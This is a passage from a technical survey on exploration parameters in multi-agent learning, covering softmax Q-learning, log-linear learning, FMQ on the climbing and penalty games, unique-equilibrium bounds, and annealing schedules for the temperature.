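In both games with aligned interests, the selected equilibrium is also the potential maximiser, so slow Q-learning and log-linear learning with a large β select the same equilibrium. Leonardos and Piliouras also simulated play from 100 starting points with ten actions per player and random potentials. The players first settled at various local peaks, then moved close to random play as exploration increased, and from every starting point ended at the best joint action. This result does not hold in every game with more than two actions,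 and one of the oldest test cases in the field is a counterexample.

### The climbing game and the penalty game

Claus and Boutilier introduced two games that became standard tests for cooperative learners. In both, the two players receive the same payoff. The climbing game has these payoffs.

| | Column a | Column b | Column c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row a | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Row b | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Row c | 0 | 0 | 5 |

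The best joint action is (a,a), but choosing a is risky while the partner is still trying out actions. Against a random partner, either player earns −6.3 on average from a. Action c earns Row 1.7 and Column 3.7, more than either other action, so both players drift towards c. Once Column mostly plays c, Row switches to b, which earns 6 instead of the 5 from c. Column then switches too, because b now earns 7 and c earns 6. Claus and Boutilier observed this sequence in experiments that started at a temperature of 10,000 and lowered it gradually. The players settled at (b,b), where both earn 7.

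Starting with a small β doesn't help here. If β rises slowly from zero, the logit equilibrium follows this route, and by β = 0.5 both players almost never choose a. Log-linear learners would do much better. At β = 1 they spend 97% of rounds at (a,a) in the long run, and by a rough calculation they take about 3,300 rounds to get there from (b,b). They succeed because a player whose partner is currently choosing a responds to the payoff of 11, whereas a Q-learner responds to an average that the −30 pulls down.

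In the penalty game, the reward is 10 at (a,a) and (c,c), 2 at (b,b), a penalty k at (a,c) and (c,a), and 0 elsewhere. Against a random partner, action a earns (10 + k)/3 on average and action b earns 2/3, so b looks better than a whenever k is below −8. Claus and Boutilier ran 100 trials at each penalty and found that the players reached one of the two best joint actions less often as the penalty grew.

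Claus and Boutilier also tested joint-action learners, which estimate the payoff of every joint action and count the partner's actions. Seeing the partner's actions hardly helped. These players learn that (a,a) pays 11, but they choose by applying softmax to the average payoff of each of their own actions, weighted by how often the partner has played each action. That average is nearly the same as an independent learner's estimate.

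The paper also gives an informal proof that both kinds of learner end up at some equilibrium, though not necessarily the best one. The proof requires that the players try every action infinitely often, that the learning rate fall at a suitable pace, and that the probability of exploring go to zero. Reducing exploration over time also slows the learners down, because they need it to move from (c,c) to (b,b).

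To improve the odds of reaching a best joint action, Claus and Boutilier biased exploration towards actions that could give high payoffs. Joint-action learners that valued each action by its highest possible payoff did poorly in a penalty game with two equally good equilibria, because they could not agree on one. When they weighted that payoff by the probability that their partner would choose the matching action, they reached a best joint action every time.

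### A rule for players who see only their own payoffs

Kapetanakis and Kudenko (2002), in *Reinforcement Learning of Coordination in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, changed the softmax for independent learners. Their rule, FMQ (short for "frequency maximum Q value"), replaces the estimate Q(x) by

Q(x) + c × F(x) × R(x),

where R(x) is the highest payoff the player has ever received from x, F(x) is the share of the times it chose x that gave this payoff, and c is a weight. They reported that agents converged almost always to the best joint action, even when failing to coordinate was costly.

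The climbing game shows why. Against a partner who chooses at random, each action gives its highest payoff a third of the time. With c = 10, the bonus for a is 10 × 11/3, or about 37. Adding a's average payoff of −6.3 gives a total of about 30, compared with at most 24 for any other action of either player.

Kapetanakis and Kudenko lower the temperature exponentially, so that after t rounds it is

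τ_max × exp(−st) + τ_∞,

where s sets the speed. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, in *A study of FMQ heuristic in cooperative multi-agent games*, plotted one successful schedule that starts at 500, falls with s = 0.006 and approaches 1. In terms of β, it rises from 0.002 towards 1.

They also compared several methods over 500 trials of 5,000 rounds, using the exploration strategy that worked best for each method. A trial succeeded if the players' preferred actions at the end formed the best joint action. The noisy versions of the climbing game pay one of two amounts with equal probability, though in the partly noisy version only (b,b) does this, paying 14 or 0. A dash marks a result that the paper does not report.

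| Method | Climbing game | Penalty game, k = −100 | Climbing, noise at (b,b) | Climbing, noise everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | 12% | 64% | – | – |
| Distributed Q-learning | 100% | 100% | 7% | – |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 100% | 100% | 60% | – |
| FMQ | 100% | 100% | 100% | 21% |
| Modified FMQ | 100% | 100% | 100% | 35% |

Distributed Q-learning values an action by the best payoff it has given. This works when payoffs are fixed, but with noisy payoffs it ranks the occasional 14 at (b,b) above the reliable 11 at (a,a). Hysteretic Q-learning uses a lower learning rate for payoffs below the current estimate than for payoffs above it, so low payoffs count for less. FMQ copes with the noise at (b,b) because the payoff there is 14 only half of the time, which lowers F(b). When every payoff is noisy, the frequency of the highest payoff is a poor guide to which action is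 best.

FMQ's success depended heavily on the exploration schedule. When the players explored at random in a constant 10% of rounds, they found the best joint action in only 23% of trials. Matignon and colleagues traced this to how the frequency is counted. If a player has chosen a many times before first receiving 11, F(a) restarts at almost zero. Their modified version resets the count whenever a player receives a new highest payoff, and succeeds with constant exploration. It also drops the weight c and values each action at (1 − F)Q + F × R.

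Later methods also change what the players estimate, because no choice of β alone can correct a misleading average. Lenient learners ignore most low payoffs early on, when the partner's exploration causes many of them, and gradually begin to count them. In deep reinforcement learning, some recent methods keep several value estimates for each agent and explore the actions on which the estimates disagree.

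### How much randomness guarantees a single outcome?

A designer who cannot control the starting point may want a β at which only one logit equilibrium exists. Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras (2023), in *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-learning Dynamics*, give a condition that works in every game, with or without a potential. Let δ be the most that one player's switch can change the payoff of another player's action. The continuous-time version of Q-learning then converges to a unique logit equilibrium if

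1/β > δ(N − 1).

The required temperature therefore rises with the number of players. In the two-by-two game, δ is 1 and the condition is β < 1, well below the true threshold of 3.13.

As with log-linear learners, the effect of N depends on how payoffs scale with it. If each of N players plays the two-by-two game with every other player and adds up the payoffs, the true threshold is 3.13/(N − 1), which falls at the same rate as the bound. If they average the payoffs, neither the bound nor the true threshold changes with N.

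A sharper condition comes from Wang (2026), in *Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points* (not the Wang of the stag-hunt paper). The idea is to follow a small disturbance around the loop between the players. In the two-by-two game, if a player's probability of choosing A rises by 0.01, the partner's payoff advantage from A rises by 1.8 × 0.01. Under the softmax, the partner's probability of choosing A then rises by at most β/4 times that amount. The disturbance shrinks on every pass if

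1.8β/4 < 1, or β < 2.22.

For general games, the paper uses the norm of a matrix to measure how strongly the payoffs respond to the players' probabilities, after removing payoff changes that cannot affect a softmax choice. The product of β and this norm must be below 2. The usual earlier argument required the product to be below 1, which gives β < 1.11 in the two-by-two game.

The constant 2 cannot be improved in general, because it is exact when two actions are equally good. If both matches in the two-by-two game paid 0.9, a second and a third equilibrium would appear at exactly β = 2.22. With payoffs of 1 and 0.8, the true threshold is higher because A's advantage delays the trap. The condition does not account for this advantage.

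| Condition for a unique equilibrium | Largest β in the two-by-two game |
|---|---|
| Hussain and colleagues | 1 |
| Earlier matrix condition | 1.11 |
| Wang | 2.22 |
| Exact threshold | 3.13 |

A small β keeps the outcome predictable but leaves the players further from a Nash equilibrium. Abdelraouf, Gupta and Shamma (2026), in *Stabilization Limits of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics*, give the bound for a large population, and the argument also works for each player of a finite game. The softmax maximises a player's average payoff plus entropy divided by β. Any other choice can therefore raise the average payoff by at most the entropy divided by β, and so

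gain from switching ≤ (log A)/β.

At β = 3 in the two-by-two game, the bound is 0.23 and the actual gain is 0.06. For the bound to guarantee a gain below 0.1, β must be at least 6.9, more than twice the value at which the trap appears. The bound also doesn't identify which equilibrium is nearby, since (A,A) and (B,B) are both Nash equilibria.

Chan and colleagues study random games with many actions and p players, where the entries in the payoff table come from a normal distribution. They express the temperature relative to the typical spread of an action's average payoffs against opponents who choose at random. For many players, their calculations suggest that a single equilibrium requires a temperature of about

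(1 + ρ) × √(e(p − 1)),

where ρ is the correlation between two players' payoffs and e is about 2.72. Games in which all players receive the same payoff have ρ = 1 and need roughly twice the temperature of zero-sum games. With ten players and identical payoffs, the formula gives about 10. An action that is one standard deviation better than another is then only about 11% more likely, so this predictability comes at the cost of almost ignoring payoffs. In simulations with two, three and five players, the predicted temperature was roughly right but tended to be too high.

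Chan and colleagues suggest this critical temperature as a reasonable choice because it avoids the worst equilibria, but they leave open which temperature gives the highest payoffs. In the two-by-two game, a β just below 3.13 gives the players an average payoff of 0.89, compared with 0.8 at (B,B) and 1 at (A,A). Hussain and colleagues show that in some games that lack a potential, players earn more while their behaviour keeps changing than they do once exploration has pushed them to an equilibrium.

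### A single learner

Some of the difficulty remains even without other players. In a bandit problem, one player repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown, random payoffs. *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile, Lugosi and Neu, 2017) studies softmax choice based on average payoffs in such problems and proves that any schedule that only ever raises β is suboptimal.

An example shows the conflict. Action A pays 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0, while B always pays 0.5. The gap between the averages is Δ = 0.1. A player who already knew the averages would choose B in round t with a probability of about exp(−0.1β). For such mistakes to add up to no more than a multiple of log T over T rounds, this probability must fall like 1/t, which requires

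β = (log t)/Δ = 10 log t.

Now suppose the player has to learn the averages and begins by trying each action once. With probability 0.4, A pays 0 and its estimate is 0. The chance of trying A again in round t is then at most exp(−0.5 × 10 log t), or t^(−5). These chances sum to less than 1% over all later rounds, so nearly 40% of players stay with the worse action permanently.

The slower schedule β = log t avoids this mistake because the player tries A often enough to learn its true average. But after a million rounds β is only 13.8, and the player still chooses B 20% of the time.

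A single β cannot suit both actions, because it should be small for an action the player has tried once and large for one it has tried a thousand times. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that a specially shaped schedule does nearly as well as possible, but setting it requires knowing the gap Δ and the number of rounds in advance. Their main fix needs neither. In the random-shock form of the softmax, the shocks added to the estimates all have a scale of 1/β. The fix instead gives each action's shock a scale of C/√n, where n is the number of times the player has tried the action and C is a constant, so less certain estimates tend to get larger shocks.

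With K actions, the total payoff lost over T rounds is then at most of order K(log T)²/Δ, while the best possible rate is of order K(log T)/Δ. A second bound, of order √(KT) log K, holds for any gap Δ. These results assume that each action's payoffs always come from the same distribution. In a game, the other players keep learning, so even a precise estimate based on a thousand trials can be out of date.

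### Learners that add up payoffs

Exponential weights is closely related to Q-learning, but each player applies the softmax to each action's total payoff, multiplied by a small step size γ, instead of its average payoff. After t rounds, this is equivalent to using β = γt with the average payoffs over all rounds so far. With γ = 0.01, the effective β is 10 after 1,000 rounds and 1,000 after 100,000. It rises without anyone adjusting it, and play becomes nearly deterministic.

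Players who see only their own payoff can estimate each action's total payoff by dividing each payoff they receive by the probability of choosing that action. A payoff of 0.8 from an action chosen 10% of the time counts as 8, which makes up for the nine rounds in ten when the player did not see that action's payoff. These estimates vary widely when a probability is close to zero, so the players also choose uniformly at random a small fraction of the time.

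Heliou, Cohen and Mertikopoulos (2017), in *Learning with Bandit Feedback in Potential Games*, prove that play converges to a Nash equilibrium with probability 1 if the step size and the random exploration shrink at suitable rates. If the exploration stays fixed, play only gets close to an equilibrium. Players who also see noisy payoffs for the actions they did not choose converge quickly without extra exploration.

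The guarantee is only of convergence to some Nash equilibrium, which may be a poor one. In the two-by-two game, A has a higher expected payoff than B only if the partner chooses A more than four ninths of the time. With small steps, players therefore end at (B,B) if both start below that share and at (A,A) if both start above it. In the climbing game, players who start with equal probabilities follow the same path as the Q-learners, through (c,c) to (b,b).

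## Should the parameter be fixed, raised over time or adapted?

The formulas so far use the gap Δ to set how large β must be and the barrier D to predict how long learning takes, but designers rarely know either number. One response is to start with a small β, so that players explore freely, and raise it during play. In optimisation this is called simulated annealing, after the slow cooling that lets a solid settle into a low-energy state. The computer proposes a random change to the current solution and always accepts an improvement. It accepts a change that worsens the objective by x with probability exp(−βx). Binary log-linear learning with a rising β is almost the same procedure, with players making the changes. Nobody has to calculate the potential, because the change in the reviser's own payoff equals the change in potential.

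### How fast β may rise

Hajek's *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing* (1988) shows how fast β can rise in simulated annealing if the process is to converge to a best solution. If round t uses β = (log t)/c, where c is a constant, the probability of being at a best solution approaches 1 if and only if c is at least the critical depth d. This depth is the largest loss that the process must accept to get from any inferior solution to a best one. More generally, a rising β gives this convergence exactly when the sum of exp(−βd) over all rounds is infinite.

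In a game with one potential maximiser, the critical depth equals the barrier D. With several maximisers, D can be larger than the critical depth because it also counts the drops in potential needed to move between them. According to *Theoretically Grounded Acceleration Techniques for Simulated Annealing* (Robini, 2012), these drops matter only if every maximiser should keep a positive probability, not if reaching any one of them is enough.

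Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis (1992), in *Simulated Annealing*, explain the condition by considering a process stuck in a trap of depth d, which escapes in any one round with a probability of about exp(−βd). If these probabilities add up to infinity over all rounds, the process is certain to escape eventually, however often it falls back in, but if their sum is finite, it may stay trapped forever.

In the two-by-two game, D is 0.8. Under the schedule β = (log t)/c, players at (B,B) leave in round t with probability

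1 / (1 + t^(0.8/c)).

With c = 0.8 this is 1/(1 + t), and its sum over rounds grows without limit. With c = 0.4, β rises twice as fast and the probability is 1/(1 + t²), which sums to only about 1.08, so many groups never leave (B,B). With c = 1.6 the players always escape, but β stays lower than it needs to be. The table gives the probability of (A,A) for players who start at (B,B).

| Rounds | c = 0.4 | c = 0.8 | c = 1.6 | Best fixed β | Best possible schedule |
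|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

Raising β too fast does more harm than raising it too slowly. With c = 0.4, about 60% of groups stay at (B,B) permanently. With c = 1.6, the players are behind after any given number of rounds but keep improving. Someone who knows only the range of the potential can therefore safely use it as c, since the range is never smaller than D.

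### Rising β in log-linear learning

Classical results on log-linear learning describe long-run play at a fixed β, and then how it changes as β grows. *Proving convergence of log-linear learning in potential games* (Tatarenko, 2014) lets β and time go to infinity together. It gives conditions under which play fails to converge, and explains how to design the parameter and the payoffs so that the probability of a potential maximiser approaches 1. A second 2014 paper, *Log-linear learning*, extends this guarantee to games with a continuous range of actions. Tatarenko's 2017 book chapter, *Logit Dynamics in Potential Games with Memoryless Players*, is also on this subject, and Maddux and colleagues credit Tatarenko's work of that year with an asymptotic rate of convergence.

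The two factors in any such rate are easy to identify. If c is larger than D, settling at the current β takes about t^(D/c) rounds, which becomes negligible compared with t. Play therefore stays close to the Gibbs distribution for the current β, and the miss probability falls like exp(−βΔ), or

t^(−Δ/c).

The miss probability falls fastest at the smallest safe value, c = D. In the two-by-two game it is then about 2t^(−1/4) for large t. Annealing errors typically fall as a power of time. *Discrete-Time Simulated Annealing* (Tang, Wu and Zhou, 2024) proves an explicit bound of this kind for minimising a function.

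Players who explore at a rate unrelated to β face the same choice between fixed and shrinking randomness. *On convergence rates of game theoretic reinforcement learning algorithms* (2016) contrasts two earlier papers. In one, a small fixed exploration rate leads to a Nash equilibrium with probability as close to 1 as desired. In the other, Zhu and Martínez let the rate shrink over time and obtain convergence with probability 1.

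Ali and colleagues prove a convergence theorem for the binary rule with noisy payoffs and β = log(1 + t). If the noise is normally distributed, the number of measurements they require per payoff grows only like (log t)³. They state that play converges to a potential maximiser with probability 1, but this claim needs two qualifications.

The schedule corresponds to c = 1, so the theorem can hold only if the payoffs are scaled so that the barrier D is at most 1. If every payoff in the two-by-two game were ten times as large, D would be 8, the chance of leaving (B,B) would fall like t^(−8), and some groups would stay there forever.

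Even when the scale is right, players may keep switching actions. In the original two-by-two game, with exact payoffs and β = log(1 + t), a player at (A,A) switches away with probability 1/(t + 2) in round t. These probabilities sum to infinity, so the players leave (A,A) infinitely often, though ever more rarely. The probability that they are at (A,A) in a given round still approaches 1. Play settles there for good only if c is at least 0.8, which ensures that the players escape (B,B), and below 1, which ensures that they leave (A,A) only finitely many times.

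### A limited number of rounds

In the two-by-two game, a well-chosen schedule beats a well-chosen fixed β only slightly. The best schedule is easy to find because play depends only on the probability that a given player is on A. In each round, the schedule uses the β that raises this probability most. For large t, that β is close to log(0.4t)/0.8, and the miss probability is about 1.6t^(−1/4). The miss probability for a fixed β tuned to the budget has the same exponent, apart from a slowly growing logarithmic factor.

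The gain is small because the game has only one trap. With several traps of different depths, the gain can be very large. An example is a two-player game with this common payoff.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **b** | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0 |
| **c** | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The best joint action is (a,a). The second best, (b,b), is only 0.05 worse, so players need a large β to distinguish the two, but they can leave (b,b) by accepting a loss of just 0.05. The trap at (c,c) is much worse and also harder to leave, since leaving it means accepting a loss of 0.5.

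No fixed β works well for both traps. For players to spend 95% of rounds at (a,a) in the long run, β must be about 61, but players who start at (c,c) would then need about 15 trillion rounds to leave. With 1,000 rounds, the best fixed β is about 11, which gives a 44% probability of (a,a) at the end. If the players use β = 10 for 800 rounds and β = 60 for the last 200, that probability rises to 94%. They leave (c,c) in the first stage, while β is small, and move from (b,b) to (a,a) in the second.

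Olivier Catoni's results on annealing with a finite budget, which Robini reviews, generalize this. Each inferior solution has a ratio, which is the loss needed to get from it to a best solution divided by its own shortfall. The largest of these ratios is the difficulty of the problem. The probability of failure after n steps can fall no faster than n^(−1/difficulty), apart from smaller factors. In the three-action game, both traps have a ratio of 1, so the error of the best schedules falls roughly like 1/n. With a fixed β, the corresponding ratio is D/Δ = 10, so the error falls only like n^(−1/10). In the two-by-two game, the difficulty and D/Δ are both 4.

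A logarithmic schedule does not achieve Catoni's rate. In the three-action game c must be at least 0.5, so the error falls like t^(−0.05/0.5), or t^(−1/10), just as with a fixed β. The schedule spends most of its rounds close to its final β. Catoni showed that exponential schedules, which multiply β by a constant factor at each step, can reach the best exponent. They pass through every scale of β, so for each trap there is a period when β is low enough for players to leave but high enough to discourage them from returning. The factor has to depend on the total number of rounds, so the players need to know that number in advance.

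Applied work mostly uses schedules of this kind, as Kapetanakis and Kudenko did for their Q-learners. Robini recommends using a fixed number of stages, holding β constant within each stage and multiplying it by the same factor between stages.

Results with these schedules are mixed. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis review tests of annealing on four optimisation problems, with the temperature falling by a constant percentage per step. Annealing beat the best specialised methods on some problems and did worse on others. In one comparison of three schedules on the same problem, solution quality differed by up to 10%.

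They also wrote that there were no convincing theoretical arguments for lowering the temperature instead of holding it constant. Catoni's exponent is such an argument, but it applies to a fixed problem as the number of steps grows. All the positive results in their review for problems of growing size used a constant temperature. Robini notes experiments in which a correctly chosen constant temperature did about as well as annealing, but adds that there is no general way to choose it. A schedule's practical advantage is therefore that it covers many values of β, so a designer does not have to guess the right one.

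### Setting β without knowing the gap

A designer can make values of β comparable between games by first dividing every payoff by the largest change in potential that one player can cause. This does not give the value of Δ. All players must use the same divisor, because otherwise their gains no longer match changes in a single potential and the Gibbs formula fails.

The entropy bound holds in every potential game and does not require a gap between the best and second-best potential values, but the β it gives, (log M)/ε, may be far too large for learning to converge in the available time.

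When the players share a common payoff, they can also change its shape. Robini describes a proof that applying an increasing, strictly concave function to the quantity being minimised always lowers the difficulty of the problem. For payoffs of at most 1, one such change replaces a payoff u by

1 − √(1 − u).

In the two-by-two game, this leaves the payoffs of 1 and 0 unchanged and lowers 0.8 to 0.55. The gap widens from 0.2 to 0.45, and the barrier falls from 0.8 to 0.55. With 1,000 rounds and a fixed β of about 8, the probability of (A,A) rises from 0.76 to 0.97, well above what any schedule achieves with the original payoffs. The designer needs to know an upper limit on the payoff, but not Δ. In a potential game where the players have different payoffs, transforming each player's payoff in this way usually leaves the game without a potential.

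Another approach is to estimate Δ and D from a trial at a small β. At β = 5 in the two-by-two game, players stay at (B,B) for 55.6 rounds on average. The average stay is 1 + exp(βD), so D is log(54.6)/5, or 0.8. They also spend about 2.7 times as many rounds at (A,A) as at (B,B), so Δ is log(2.7)/5, or 0.2. The rule for a limited budget requires only these two numbers. The estimates are less reliable in a large game, because a short trial shows only the traps that the players happen to reach.

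#### Restarts and the best joint action seen

A group can try several values of β instead of one, or restart from random joint actions, and then return to the best joint action it has seen. If each run independently finds the best joint action with probability s, all k runs fail with probability (1 − s)^k. In the two-by-two game, players who start at random and then always make a best response reach (A,A) half the time. Ten restarts all fail about once in a thousand attempts and take about 20 rounds in total.

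The group must be able to tell which joint action was best. This is simple when all players receive the same payoff. In other potential games, the players can track the potential relative to its starting value by adding up the payoff changes of the players who revise their actions, but errors accumulate if payoffs are noisy. To compare different runs, the players must also know the difference in potential between the runs' starting points.

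Restarts scale badly with the number of players. With 20 separate pairs playing the two-by-two game, a random start followed by best responses puts all pairs at (A,A) about once in a million attempts, and each further pair doubles the expected number of attempts. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis describe a similar example by Hajek, made of many copies of a three-state problem. At a suitable constant temperature, the expected time to find the optimum grows only polynomially with the number of copies, and repeated local search does worse.

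Keeping the best joint action seen also means that a smaller β is usually better, because the players only have to find the maximiser, not stay there. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis point out that the probability that even a random walk (β = 0) has not visited an optimum falls exponentially with time, whereas the proven bound for annealing falls only as a power of time. They do not recommend random walks, because the constants in both bounds are so large that the comparison is of little use for realistic budgets. The constants are often larger than the number of possible solutions, so the theory does not even prove that annealing is faster than checking every solution in turn.

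#### Observed switching rates

Players can also set the first and last β of a schedule from the share of proposed switches to a worse action that they accept, as Robini recommends. The first β should allow many of these switches and the last should allow hardly any. This requires only a short trial run and no knowledge of Δ.

A low switching rate shows that play has settled, but not that it has settled on the best joint action. At β = 10 in the two-by-two game, players leave (B,B) about once in 3,000 rounds and (A,A) about once in 22,000, so most groups in either position would see no switch over 1,000 rounds. A rule that lowers β whenever play has been still for a while would let players leave (B,B), but it would also disturb them at (A,A). To avoid this, the group could remember the best joint action seen and return to it if the new exploration finds nothing better.

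Rules of this kind are practical methods without a general guarantee. Hajek's theorem assumes a schedule fixed in advance, whereas here β depends on how play has gone. Even with a fixed schedule, it is difficult to know when to stop, because the number of steps needed for a given confidence depends on constants that are hard to determine. This problem is the starting point of *A stopping criterion for logarithmic simulated annealing* (Albrecht, 2006).

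### Values used in practice

Under the softmax, a player choosing between two actions picks the worse one 1% of the time when its payoff is lower by 4.6/β. Calculating this gap helps compare published values of β across different payoff units.

| Work | Payoffs | β | Loss accepted 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues, wireless devices | Data rates in bits per second per hertz, about 25 in total | 100 | 0.046 |
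| Maddux and colleagues, random games | Common payoff from 0 to 1 | 60 to 120 | 0.04 to 0.08 |
| Hill and colleagues, resource coverage | Resource values up to 1 | 9.3 | 0.49 |

Hill and colleagues deliberately chose a low value to limit the damage when agents lose contact with each other. The wireless example is the closest to an engineering application. In its simulations, 15 devices share five channels with five ordinary phones. If each device chooses only a channel, there are 5^15 joint actions, or about 30 billion. The entropy bound then limits the long-run shortfall at β = 100 to 24.1/100, or 0.24, which is about 1% of the total data rate. For the same 1% target and a very small gap, Maddux and colleagues' formula gives a β of about 240 in these units. So β = 100 is a reasonable choice for the long run.

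The simulations last 500 iterations, which is far too short for long-run theory to apply. With 20 users and five channels, each user-channel combination comes up about five times. A device offered a channel that lowers its payoff by 0.06 accepts about once in 400 comparisons, so devices almost always move to channels that raise their payoff. This explains why the data rate rises quickly and then flattens. The plots compare the result with that of another heuristic, so they show that nearly greedy play finds good channel allocations, but they give little evidence of whether it would leave a poor one.

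The schedule in the convergence theorem, β = log(1 + t), reaches only 6.2 after 500 iterations, when a device would still accept a loss of 0.74 about 1% of the time. It would need about 10^43 iterations to reach the β of 100 that the simulations use from the start.
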